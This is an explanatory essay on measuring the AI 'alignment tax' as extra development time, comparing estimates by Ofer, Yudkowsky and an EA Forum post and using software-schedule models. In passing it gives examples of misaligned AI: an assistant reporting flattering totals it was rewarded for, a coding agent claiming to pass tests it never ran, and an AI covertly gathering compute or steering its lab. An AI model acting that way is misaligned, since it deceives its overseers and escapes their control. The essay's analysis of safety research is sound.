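# Measuring the cost of AI alignment as extra development time under a fixed budget

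## What it costs to make an AI system aligned, and three ways to count it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it. It takes researchers, computing power and time, and it sometimes leaves the finished system less useful. An aligned system therefore tends to cost more than an equally capable one built without the same care. Researchers call the difference the alignment cost, or more often the alignment tax or safety tax. Its size matters because developers choose whether to pay it. Most companies would probably build the aligned version of a system if it cost 2% more, but many would be tempted not to if it cost ten times as much.

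In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition, an assistant that miscounts the rows of a spreadsheet because it lacks ability can still be aligned. It is misaligned if it counts them correctly but reports a more flattering total because flattering totals earned better ratings during its training. Christiano compared a misaligned system to a bad employee, in a world that might have ten such employees for every human.

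Only the cost of fixing the second kind of failure counts as alignment cost. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the tax in Christiano's scheme is the "extra technical cost for safety" and applies to alignment, not competence. The money a company spends on teaching its assistant to count rows is an ordinary development cost.

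Other definitions are more demanding than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the alignment problem as getting AI systems to pursue goals in keeping with what people value or with their interests, and it counts developers among those people. Any estimate of the cost depends on the definition used. A system that only has to follow its developer's instructions should cost less to build than one that must also, for example, obey the law when its developer would rather it didn't. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers this stricter requirement and acknowledges that it could bring technical, financial and procedural burdens that other systems avoid.

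Nobody yet knows how to meet even the modest standard reliably. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies have no clear method for training models that dependably pursue the intended goals, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. We can add up what companies spend on alignment today, but we can only guess what it would cost to align a much more capable system, because no one has finished that work.

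### How the idea got its name

The idea of the cost predates the phrase. In February 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The page's summary gives mundane reasons for the added time: extra code, extra testing, and not being able to do everything the fastest way. Yudkowsky also quantified the delay in a proposition that readers could vote on.

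The name that stuck, *alignment tax*, comes from a talk Christiano gave in 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary lists the talk as the first attested use of the term and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Much of the transcript, published as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, concerns ways to reduce the tax. The online forum LessWrong, where a good deal of alignment research first appears, summarizes Christiano's position as a choice between two responses. Companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding aligned versions of the kinds already in use.

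The meaning of "alignment tax" has shifted. Yudkowsky wrote about time, and Christiano about the gap between an AI that is competent and an AI that is robustly trying to help. Machine learning papers then used the phrase more narrowly for a loss of ability, which is the only sense Wiktionary records. Wiktionary quotes a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI on training language models to follow instructions. They wanted a procedure without an alignment tax, because the tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race between the United States and China to build AGI, includes time again, describing the tax as a "computational and temporal burden" that slows development. On LessWrong, the term covers developer time, extra computing power, worse performance and money.

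The claim that a method carries "a 10% alignment tax" is ambiguous. It could mean that the method lowers a test score by 10%, costs 10% more or takes 10% longer to develop.

### Worse, more expensive or later

Suppose a company plans to release a programming agent in January on a budget of $100 million, but its engineers find that the agent sometimes reports passing tests it never ran. The company could bar the agent from the tasks where this happens and release a worse product on time and within budget. It could instead add a second team and rent more machines, spending perhaps $130 million to release the full product in January. Or it could keep its current team and release the full product in June. A real company would probably do a bit of each, which makes the total cost easy to miss. Someone who looks only at the product's test scores in June won't see the extra spending or the delay.

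In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) drew these distinctions to study a related question: when aligned systems would lose out to unaligned ones. He noticed that people who called a system "competitive" usually meant its performance, sometimes its cost, and sometimes both. He called a system performance-competitive to the extent that it performs the relevant tasks well compared with competing systems. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than its competitors to build, operate, or both. It is date-competitive to the extent that it can be created sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

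A proposal can do well on one count and badly on another. Kokotajlo judged that value learning, which trains the best existing AI to have human values, would add little cost and lose little performance but would probably be slow to get right. He expected iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that trains AIs to imitate humans and then scales them up, to be available reasonably soon but to be more expensive and less capable. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", and readers who knew the second scheme better disputed his view of it. Even if he was wrong about these examples, a proposal can still score differently on different counts. Which of the three counts matters most depends on the kind of competition the system faces.

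*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) gives a similar list. Jan Leike had dealt with these costs firsthand at OpenAI, where his alignment team had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Developers of such systems first "pretrain" a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to behave as they want. Leike's three taxes all concern the second stage.

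The performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores on a capability than the pretrained model. The development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers that alignment requires. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one, which was about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, his team could reuse enough data and code to align a model in three months, though he expected this saving to end once models became too capable for the same techniques to work.

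The two lists look equivalent, and on performance they nearly are, but they use different baselines. Kokotajlo compares a system with its rivals, while Leike compares it with its own unaligned version. A model could therefore have a heavy performance tax in Leike's sense and still outperform everything else on the market, if its developer had started far enough ahead.

Cost-competitiveness and the development tax overlap less. Cost-competitiveness includes the expense of running a system as well as building it, while the development tax covers only building. Leike counts running costs under performance instead, because he would like to express a loss of ability as the extra computing power needed to make up for it each time someone uses the model.

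Kokotajlo's and Leike's measures differ most in how they count time. Kokotajlo asks when a system can exist, so he counts every delay, including years of research before any training. Leike counts only the time after the pretrained model is finished. If a company spends two years inventing a safer way to pretrain and then needs only a month of further training, its time-to-deployment tax is one month, but its loss in date-competitiveness could be more than two years. This tax can also count too much. Leike remarks that pretrained models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", and a company with no interest in alignment would still have had to spend some of those nine months making GPT-3 useful to customers, so the nine months overstate the time that alignment added.

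Leike also gives a reason for keeping time separate from the rest. He argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily move to a rival. An AI system that a laboratory uses for alignment research has no customers to lose, so Leike thought that a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable there, depending on how much work the system had to do. A delay would still do harm, because if alignment falls behind while capabilities keep improving, the remaining option is to slow or pause AI progress. That requires developers to coordinate, which he expected to be very difficult. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, they led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

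### Two things fixed, one free

Both lists involve the same three quantities: how capable the system is, when it arrives, and how much its developer spends. Extra care means accepting at least one of lower capability, a later arrival, or higher spending. Holding two of the quantities fixed and measuring the change in the third gives a single number for the cost.

| Measure | Held fixed | Free to vary |
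|---|---|---|
| Performance gap: how much worse the aligned system does on a task | Date and spending | Capability |
| Compute overhead (k): how many times more computing power the aligned system needs | Capability and date | Spending, in the form of computing power |
| Time multiplier (M): how many times longer the aligned project takes | Capability and spending per year | Date |

The cost of extra safety research can appear as lost service or as delay, depending on where the laboratory gets the computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). Suppose the laboratory doubles the safety share to 10%. If it takes the five percentage points from customers, they lose a ninth of their computing power, but new capabilities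 still arrive on their original dates. If it takes them from capability research, customers keep their share, but new capabilities arrive later. In Gan's calibration, halving the capability research share would slow that research to about 71% of its original pace, and by the same rule a drop from 50% to 45% would slow it by about 5%.

The time multiplier puts the whole cost into the date. It compares two imagined projects with the same resources. The baseline project reaches some stated capability as fast as it can, with no alignment requirement. The aligned project must reach the same capability and also meet a stated standard of alignment. Then

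M = (time the aligned project needs) / (time the baseline project needs).

If the baseline project would take 4 years and the aligned project 6, M is 6/4, or 1.5.

M is a ratio, so the extra time it represents depends on the length of the project. An M of 1.5 adds two years to a four-year project and three months to a six-month one. The aligned project also costs more money, because the budget is fixed per year. If both projects spend $1 billion annually, the aligned one costs $6 billion over six years and the other costs $4 billion over four. If the total budget were fixed instead, the aligned project would have to spread the same $4 billion over a longer period, and the ratio could be quite different.

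LessWrong describes two extremes between which the alignment tax should fall, and both can be expressed in terms of M. With "No Tax", aligning the system requires nothing extra, so M is 1. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, so the aligned project never reaches the stated capability and M has no finite value.

M cannot be less than 1, even though alignment sometimes makes systems better. Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, although the comparison left out the drawback of refusing legitimate requests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls such cases an "alignment subsidy". A performance tax can therefore be negative, because it is measured against a particular pretrained model that has had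 no alignment training. M is measured against a baseline project that has no duty to align its system but may still use alignment techniques. A team that wants to finish as fast as it can will use every technique that saves it time, so both projects get the subsidy, and M counts only the work that the baseline team would have skipped.

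## The question: two projects, one budget, how many times longer

Nobody has run a baseline project and an aligned project side by side, so any value of M is a judgement. Three versions of the question are detailed enough to compare: Yudkowsky's from 2017, one by a LessWrong commenter called Ofer from 2019, and one in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Only Ofer gave the two projects a budget. Ofer's answer, a median of roughly 46, is by far the highest, but it applies to only one narrowly defined method of alignment.

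### One company on $10 million a year

In the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published in October 2017, Christiano (2019) described a way to make an AI system more capable without losing its alignment. The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

IDA begins with a system that people already trust, in the simplest case a human. Amplification makes that system smarter, for example by giving it longer to think or by having a group of copies split a question into parts and answer each part separately. A group is slow and expensive to run, so the next step, distillation, trains a single new model to predict the answer the group would reach. The new model is less capable than the group but more capable than any one of its members, and it answers directly. The team then amplifies the new model and repeats both steps as many times as needed.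 If neither step damages alignment, the last model should be as trustworthy as the human at the start, and much more capable.

Christiano's example in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* was DeepMind's Go program, which had improved itself in a similar way. One part of AlphaGo Zero learned to guess good moves without searching ahead. To choose a move, the program ran 1,600 steps of search guided by those guesses, and it then trained the guessing part to predict what the search had chosen. As the guesses improved, so did the search, which gave the guessing part better moves to learn from. Christiano did not think this kind of search would keep a system aligned if it pursued goals in the real world, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might do so.

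Ofer thought distillation would be the hardest step to make safe. The new model learns from examples of the crowd's answers (supervised learning), and a model can match every example and still behave badly in a case the examples don't cover. Safeguards such as adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make the model fail and training it on them, might fix this. But Ofer expected a developer limited to trustworthy training methods to fall behind developers who could use any method. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how far behind, and Ofer replied with a thought experiment and a list of probabilities.

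Imagine that OpenAI set out to build an AGI agent as fast as it could, and that this would take X years. OpenAI has $10 million a year to spend, the world around it stays the same, it does no neuroscience, and it causes no disasters by accident. Now imagine that under the same conditions it set out to build an aligned IDA agent with the capabilities of AGI. How long would that take? Ofer suggested that readers write down their own answers before looking at these:

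| Time needed is at most | Ofer's credence | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0X | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 1.1X | 3% | 2.9 |
| 1.2X | 3% | 0 |
| 1.5X | 4% | 1 |
| 2X | 5% | 1 |
| 5X | 10% | 5 |
| 10X | 30% | 20 |
| 100X | 60% | 30 |
| Longer than 100X, or never | not listed | 40 |

X is the time the baseline project needs, so the multiples are values of M for this one method. The credences are cumulative, so the 10% at 5X includes the 5% at 2X. Ofer gave a 95% chance that the aligned project would take more than twice as long, and a 70% chance that it would take more than ten times as long. The list stops at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of the aligned project taking more than a hundred times as long or never finishing.

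At the top of the table, Ofer gave a 2.9% probability to safe distillation taking up to 10% longer, but only 2% to the much wider range from 10% longer to twice as long. With numbers this small, rounding may explain some of the difference. It would also fit a belief that safe distillation will take either almost no extra time or more than twice as long.

The median lies between 10X, where the credence is 30%, and 100X, where it is 60%. 50% is two thirds of the way from 30% to 60%. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the time gets the same share, the median is 10 to the power of 1⅔, or about 46X. If it is spread evenly on an ordinary scale, the median is 70X. Ofer didn't choose between these, so 46X is only a reasonable reading of the table. If X were ten years, a project begun in 2019 would take until around 2480 at 46X, and would still be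 using the computers of 2019, because the outside world does not change in this scenario.

We can't calculate a mean from the table, because nothing limits how long the slowest 40% could take. If any of them never finish, the average is infinite. The minimum is about 44X, the value if every project finished at the bottom of its range, with the slowest 40% all finishing at exactly 100X. That group contributes 40X of the 44X, so any estimate of Ofer's average would depend mostly on a guess about cases that Ofer did not describe.

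Ofer's version of IDA was also deliberately narrow, since under a broad enough definition almost anything would count as IDA, including a few alignment researchers brainstorming at a whiteboard. Distillation had to consist of supervised learning, plus whatever was needed to make that learning safe, although the amplified system could improve the distillation process. Ofer acknowledged that this might exclude the most promising forms of IDA, including ones in which humans take part in distillation.

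Without this restriction, an aligned project could use narrow IDA or any other method, so if it chose well it would never need longer than narrow IDA would. Ofer's 5% probability of finishing within 2X is therefore a minimum for alignment by any method. Someone could accept the whole table and still believe that the best method would take only 1.2X. Much of the 40% at the bottom may represent the possibility that narrow IDA doesn't work, in which case a sensible team would try something else, though it might take years to find that out, and those years would count. Ofer offered to estimate the development time for aligned agents in general, but nobody in the thread accepted.

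The reasoning behind the numbers was brief. Ofer saw no reason to expect the best system humans could trust to perform about as well as the best system of any kind. Ofer expected the unrestricted system to perform much better, but knew of no strong evidence either way. Wei Dai agreed that someone who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who also has to optimize for safety. Both arguments suggest that M is above 1, but neither justifies a value as high as 46.

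Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he wrote that there was a good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of the most advanced agents that learn by trial and error. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so this doesn't directly contradict Ofer's table. Ofer thought amplification might be the most promising approach available, but that it would probably need government help because aligned systems would otherwise be too far behind to compete.

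### At least 50%, or two years

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 proposition for readers who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Such readers should agree that a very intelligent AI will not automatically share human values, but many still doubted that alignment would add much development time.

Yudkowsky asked them to compare two projects with similar computing power and access to the same ideas about how to build AGI. One project takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, with no limits on what it can do. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The proposition is true if, in the ordinary case, the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He meant serial time, the time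 taken by steps that must happen one after another however many people are available.

The phrase "whichever is less" makes the claim weaker than it first appears. If the baseline project takes B years, the careful one has to take at least B + 0.5B or B + 2, and the smaller of these is enough. In terms of M, the proposition requires

M ≥ 1.5 if B is 4 years or less, and M ≥ 1 + 2/B if B is longer.

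| Baseline project | Careful project needs at least | Smallest M that makes the proposition true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 12 years | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 22 years | 1.1 |

Someone who expects the baseline project to take twenty years can agree with Yudkowsky while believing that alignment adds only two years, or 10%. Later on the same page, he restated the claim as at least 50% more development time, without the two-year alternative. Under that version, if the baseline project takes ten years, the careful project takes at least fifteen years instead of at least twelve.

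Both versions set a minimum for M and are true whether M is 1.5 or 50, so we can't tell from the proposition how long Yudkowsky thought the careful project would take. If we apply Ofer's table here, it gives narrow IDA a 96% chance of taking more than 1.5 times as long.

Yudkowsky described where he expected the extra time to go. The careful team has to build tools for inspecting the AI's thinking, perhaps including a second AI, trained on different data, to check the first. It can't put a huge neural network into a part of the system that humans need to understand. It can't rent machines from Amazon, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code and doesn't want the AI in close contact with the internet. A human has to approve every major event, so the system can run no faster than people can review it. Before the AI acts, the team talks with it at length about what it expects to happen.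 When something strange occurs, the team stops to find out why, while the other project tries patches until the system seems to run again.

More money would reduce some of these delays. For example, it could pay for a second group to build the inspection tools while the first group builds the AI. It would help much less when a reviewer must understand one event before the next can happen.

He did not think his conclusion depended on this particular list. A team that doesn't fully understand its own system can't tell in advance which part will come closest to failing, so it has to strengthen all of them, including many that would have been fine. He argued that anyone with a concrete plan for alignment would therefore end up with some list of time-consuming precautions. He based the 50% figure mostly on comparisons with other kinds of engineering, such as rockets and hospital equipment. The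 argument from precautions supports an M above 1 but doesn't establish how far above, so the reliability of the 50% figure depends on those comparisons.

### A ratio for the whole world

The 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares two versions of the world instead of two projects. In one, nobody builds AGI until people are more than 95% confident that it is safe. The other is today's world. The post defines the alignment tax as the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI in the cautious world, divided by the number it would need to build AGI in today's world.

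The post assigns values to three camps. It puts machine learning researchers who dismiss alignment as trivial at about 1, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which consider the problem real but tractable, at around 1.1 to 1.5. Many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, give significant credence to values of 2 or more and some probability to much higher ones.

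None of these people had answered the question. The author inferred the numbers from what each camp seemed to believe, so they reflect one informed reader's view of the disagreement in 2023. The author also thought much of the uncertainty was Knightian, meaning nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on it. If so, nobody knows nearly enough to justify the precision of Ofer's table, which starts at a tenth of a percent.

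The post mainly argues that researchers should work on finding out which camp is right. If the ratio is close to 1, humanity can more or less carry on as it is. If alignment is out of reach for the next fifty years, the author sees no option except coordinating to stop AGI development, however difficult.

Neither world has a spending cap. If progress were slow, people in the cautious world could hire many more alignment researchers, and computers would be cheaper by the time they finished. Both would make the wait shorter than it would be for a single company with a fixed budget. The choice of baseline also lowers the ratio. AI companies already do some alignment work, and any time it adds to the arrival of AGI is part of both waits, so the ratio covers only the delay beyond that.

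Both waits also start on the day someone asks the question, so the ratio can change even if nobody learns anything about alignment. Suppose the cautious world would always need ten more years than ours. When AGI is twenty years away, the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, which is within the range the author gave to the leading companies. When AGI is two years away, the ratio is 12/2, or 6. A value from 2023 may therefore be badly out of date, even if its author was right about the length of the delay.

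### What each version leaves open

| | Ofer | Yudkowsky | Effective Altruism Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An AGI agent, built as soon as possible | An unlimited superintelligence, built by cutting every corner | AGI, in the world as it is |
| Aligned version | An aligned agent with AGI capabilities, built by narrow IDA | An aligned advanced AI, built by any method | Aligned AGI, built by any method |
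| Safety standard | "Aligned", with no probability attached | Over 25% chance of success | Over 95% confidence before anyone builds it |
| Resources | $10 million a year for each project | Similar computing power | No limit |
| Outside world | Stays the same | Both projects have the same ideas about AGI | Keeps changing |
| Answer | Median near 46 | At least 1.5, or two years | About 1, 1.1 to 1.5, or 2 and above |

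The answers in the last row could all be right, even though they differ widely. Alignment by the best available method might take 1.3 times as long for the whole world, twice as long for a careful project with a fixed amount of computing power, and 46 times as long for a small company that can use only narrow IDA.

M compares two systems of equal capability, but Yudkowsky's two projects may not meet that condition, because an "aligned advanced AI" could be much weaker than an unlimited superintelligence. If the careful project takes 50% longer to build a weaker system, it would need more time to match the other project, so M would be higher than the ratio he described. Ofer and the 2023 post use the same target for both projects but don't define AGI, so people who imagine different systems will give different answers.

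The safety standards are even further apart. A project that satisfies Yudkowsky could have a 74% chance of failure, while in the cautious world of the 2023 post the chance must be below 5%. The two standards also measure different things. Yudkowsky's 25% is the chance that the project succeeds, whether or not anyone can demonstrate it. The 95% is how confident people must be before they build. Researchers might come up with a perfectly safe design and then spend ten years gathering enough evidence to convince themselves. By Yudkowsky's standard they could have gone ahead at the start, but in the cautious world all ten years count towards the ratio.

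### Why one number is not enough

Even with the wording settled, M would still depend on how capable the system has to be and how much risk is acceptable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, showed how to draw that dependence for any dangerous technology. He wanted a picture that allowed for two ways he had noticed people talking about alignment. They sometimes talk about solving the problem, as though no more effort would then be needed, and sometimes about a safety tax, as though the extra effort would go on forever.

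In his view, each level of capability requires some level of safety to avert the danger. He measured both levels by the total work needed to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months, so he could divide one by the other. A safety tax of 10% means a dollar of safety work for every ten dollars of capability work.

Cotton-Barratt called some problems once-and-done. Engineers who have invented fire-resistant materials, for example, can use them in far larger buildings than they first had in mind, with little extra work. Other problems are ongoing, such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways in and defenders have to keep up. He thought that many problems were a mixture, with one large solution followed by a smaller, ongoing effort.

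His tax is easy to turn into M if we assume that both projects spend money at the same steady rate and that extra work always takes extra time. If C is the cost of the capability work and S the cost of the safety work, then

M = (C + S) / C = 1 + S/C.

Suppose three technologies each need $2 billion of safety work by the time developers have spent $4 billion on capability. M is 1.5 for all of them. The next table shows what happens if developers continue until they have spent $20 billion on capability.

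| How the safety work grows | Safety work at $20 billion | M at $4 billion | M at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-and-done: it stays the same | $2 billion | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| In proportion to capability work | $10 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With the square of capability work | $50 billion | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Even a perfect measurement of M at the lower level would not show which row applied. Yudkowsky's proposition implies a shape for the curve, perhaps by accident. The delay he requires grows with the project for baselines of up to four years, like the safety work in the second row, and stays at two years for longer baselines, like a once-and-done problem.

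Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt drew several curves, like contours on a map, one for each level of acceptable risk. He expected the contours to be close together where engineers understand a problem well, because extra safety then mostly means adding backups in case of accidents. He thought they might be far apart for a problem like AI safety, whose difficulty nobody knows. If $1 billion of safety work gave a $4 billion project a 25% chance of success, but a 95% chance required $20 billion of safety work, M would be 1.25 by the first standard and 6 by the second for the same project. These figures are invented, but they show why an answer to Yudkowsky's question can't be used as an answer to the question in the 2023 post.

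Three days later, in *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt guessed at the shape of the curve for AI. He was considering existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. He expected the tax to be low for early AGI, because a system about as smart as a human would have few ways to cause such a catastrophe. It would struggle to gain power of its own, or to secretly gather enough computing power to become a leading AI laboratory. It might try to steer a laboratory from the inside, but the staff would be watching for that and would control the hardware.

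He expected the tax to be low again once the technology matured. By then researchers, or their AI systems, would have worked out most of the theory and could build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision. The tax would peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

Part of his reason is that AI will increasingly do the research itself. The tax goes up if AI learns to do capability research before safety research, and down if the order is reversed. Cotton-Barratt thought capability research was more likely to come first in the middle period, because progress in capability is easier to score, and an AI can improve quickly at work with a clear score. Good safety research may also require a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research does not. He said he was not very confident in any of this, but thought it "better to be wrong than vague".

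*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports his view that the hardest part is still to come. It argues that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing their work directly, and that nobody had really faced the problem of supervising systems beyond human understanding. That fits a tax that starts low and rises, but doesn't show whether it later falls.

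A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post questioned whether the curve would fall. Cotton-Barratt had assumed that systems close to strong superintelligence would be philosophically competent "in some sense". The reader put the chance of that at only 30 or 40% without a special effort by developers, even if the systems were trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he needed only the weaker ability to reason well about questions with factual answers that nobody can yet test. He considered how to keep an AI aligned to be one of those questions. If he is wrong about this, the curve may stay high, and M for a strong superintelligence could be much larger than he expected.

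If he is right, the choice of target can hide most of the difficulty. Suppose that M is 1.1 after $1 billion of capability work, 2 after $5 billion and 1.3 after $20 billion. Someone who looks only at early AGI and mature superintelligence will see 1.1 and 1.3, and may conclude that alignment is never very expensive. But between the first billion and the fifth, the aligned project has to do $4.9 billion of safety work alongside $4 billion of capability work, so it moves at less than half the speed of the baseline project.

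## How a spending cap turns extra work into extra time

The formula M = 1 + S/C holds only if both projects spend money at the same steady rate. In the earlier example, the baseline project has $4 billion of work and the aligned one has $6 billion, so M is 1.5 when each spends $1 billion a year. If the aligned project spends $1.5 billion a year while the baseline stays at $1 billion, both finish in four years and M is 1. If the aligned project spends $2 billion a year, it finishes in three years and M drops to 0.75, as though alignment saved time. Alignment adds $2 billion of work in all three cases, but M falls in the last two because it measures only time, and the aligned project has a larger annual budget.

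### A yearly limit, a total limit and no limit

Start with a static world, where chips never get cheaper and nobody outside the project has a useful idea. Let W be the baseline project's work, measured by what it costs, and suppose that alignment multiplies the work by r. Under an annual cap of b dollars,

baseline time = W/b, aligned time = rW/b, and so M = r.

The cap cancels out, so a project with $10 million a year has the same M as one with $10 billion a year, although it takes a thousand times as long. This assumes that the team can cut the work into pieces of any size, and that a dollar buys the same amount of progress however much the team spends that year. In practice, the first assumption fails when budgets are small and the second fails when they are large.

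With a total cap of $5 billion instead, the baseline project can complete its $4 billion of work, but the aligned project runs out of money with $1 billion of work left. Waiting doesn't help, because nothing gets cheaper in a static world, so the aligned project never finishes and M is infinite. With a total cap of $7 billion, both projects finish, and M is the same as with no cap, because a total cap doesn't limit how fast they spend.

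With no cap, a project that has more work can hire more people, and the time grows more slowly than the work. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives a formula for this, fitted to 161 software projects:

months = 3.67 × (person-months of effort)^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91).

E describes how quickly effort grows as programs get bigger. In the manual's worked example, E is 1.15, which makes F 0.328. A program of 100,000 lines then takes 587 person-months of effort, or about 30 months for a team of 20. A project that needs eight times the effort takes 8^0.328, or 1.98, times as long, which is about 59 months with a team of 80.

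| Work compared with the baseline | M under an annual cap | M with no cap, using F = 0.328 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| 2 times | 2 | 1.26 |
| 8 times | 8 | 1.98 |
| 46 times | 46 | 3.5 |

If Ofer's median of 46 came entirely from extra work, removing the budget limit would reduce it to 3.5. This estimate applies a formula based on ordinary software from before 2000 far outside its original range, and an AI project also has to wait for training runs. The conclusion that removing the limit would lower the median is therefore more reliable than the figure of 3.5.

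A manager can also pay to beat the normal schedule. In COCOMO II, finishing in 85% of the usual time takes 14% more effort, and finishing in 75% of it, the fastest schedule the model covers, takes 43% more. At the 85% schedule, an aligned project with 1.5 times the work could finish in 0.97 times the baseline's normal schedule, for about 1.7 times the labour cost. Stretching a schedule to 160% of normal doesn't reduce the effort, so a project that is too expensive for its total cap can't get under it by taking longer.

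### Work that more people can't speed up

COCOMO's team of 80 was planned from the start. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) explains why adding people later is much less effective. Multiplying the number of people by the number of months gives a project's cost, but not its progress. People and months are interchangeable only for jobs like reaping wheat, where workers don't need to talk to one another. On a software project, somebody has to train the newcomers, and if every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team of 20 has 190 pairs and a team of 80 has 3,160.

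Brooks's example is a job that three people should finish in four months, but the first month's work takes two months. The manager adds two people, one of the original three spends a month training them, and the team has to divide the work again and test it for longer. The product arrives as late as it would have without the new people. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

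An alignment problem could easily put a project in this position. If the team learns only from its final tests that the system deceives people, it discovers the extra work when hiring helps least. Brooks thought that no part of a schedule was more sequential than debugging and testing, and he set aside half of the schedule for them. He thought managers could plan for fewer people and more months, at the risk that the product would be obsolete when it was finished. An annual cap requires this trade, the only one he considered workable, and in a static world the product can't become obsolete.

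Some steps have to happen in sequence, however early the team hires. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a chain any faster.

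Twenty people need 50 years. Four of them follow the chains for the first 25 years while the other sixteen work on the pieces, and then all twenty spend another 25 years on the remaining pieces. Forty people need 25 years, because 36 of them can finish all 180 pieces while the other four follow the chains. Adding more than forty people saves no time, because the chains still take 25 years.

Soares's model has no baseline project, so it doesn't give a value for M. Suppose the capability work takes 200 person-years and people can divide it however they like. The aligned project must do both this work and the 1,000 person-years of alignment research.

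| People the annual cap pays for | Baseline project | Aligned project | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 years | 60 years | 6 |
| 40 | 5 years | 30 years | 6 |
| 100 | 2 years | 25 years | 12.5 |
| 200 | 1 year | 25 years | 25 |

A larger budget can raise or lower M. With up to 48 people, M is the ratio of the work, 1,200 to 200. Above that, extra money speeds up only the baseline project, so M rises even though the aligned project gets no slower. If capability research were the serial part and alignment research the divisible part, M would fall towards 1 as the budget grew.

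Soares made up his numbers as an illustration and said his real view was more complicated. He expected theoretical work on how minds pursue goals to be the most serial, because researchers may have to replace bad concepts with better ones several times. He thought 25 years was fast for that. He expected studying the behaviour of existing systems to be more parallel, since many people can make observations at once.

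Soares also considered the objection that a few years might be enough once something close to AGI exists, because researchers will have a real artificial mind to study and far more talented people will want to study it. He answered that this works only if little of the research is serial, and pointed to the history of mathematics and physics, where new concepts have sometimes needed a new generation of researchers. Those examples show that theoretical progress can be slow, but they don't establish that alignment needs that kind of progress. InstructGPT, for example, came out of training and human ratings, without a new theory of minds.

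Parallel work can also be slow if the budget is small. Soares thought the parallel part would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years than 180 people five years, with only a tenth of the 1,800 doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years of salary for 900 person-years of useful research. Under a cap that pays for 40 people at a time, the work would take 450 years, far longer than any of the chains.

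### Which of Yudkowsky's delays money can shorten

Yudkowsky's 2017 page lists general ways that strict safety requirements slow engineering, along with the particular precautions he imagined for AI. He didn't sort them into delays that money can shorten and delays that it can't, but one category fits most of them better than the other.

| Source of delay | Purchasable or serial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
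| Added components, such as monitoring tools | Purchasable | A second team can build them alongside the main system |
| Properties that every part must have | Mostly purchasable | Many people can rework many parts, though they have to keep their changes consistent |
| Repeated adjustment towards a complicated goal | Serial | Each round starts from the results of the last |
| Longer tests | Both | Teams can test components side by side, but can't test the whole system until it exists |
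| Slower approvals | Mostly serial | Extra reviewers shorten a queue, but not a chain of decisions |
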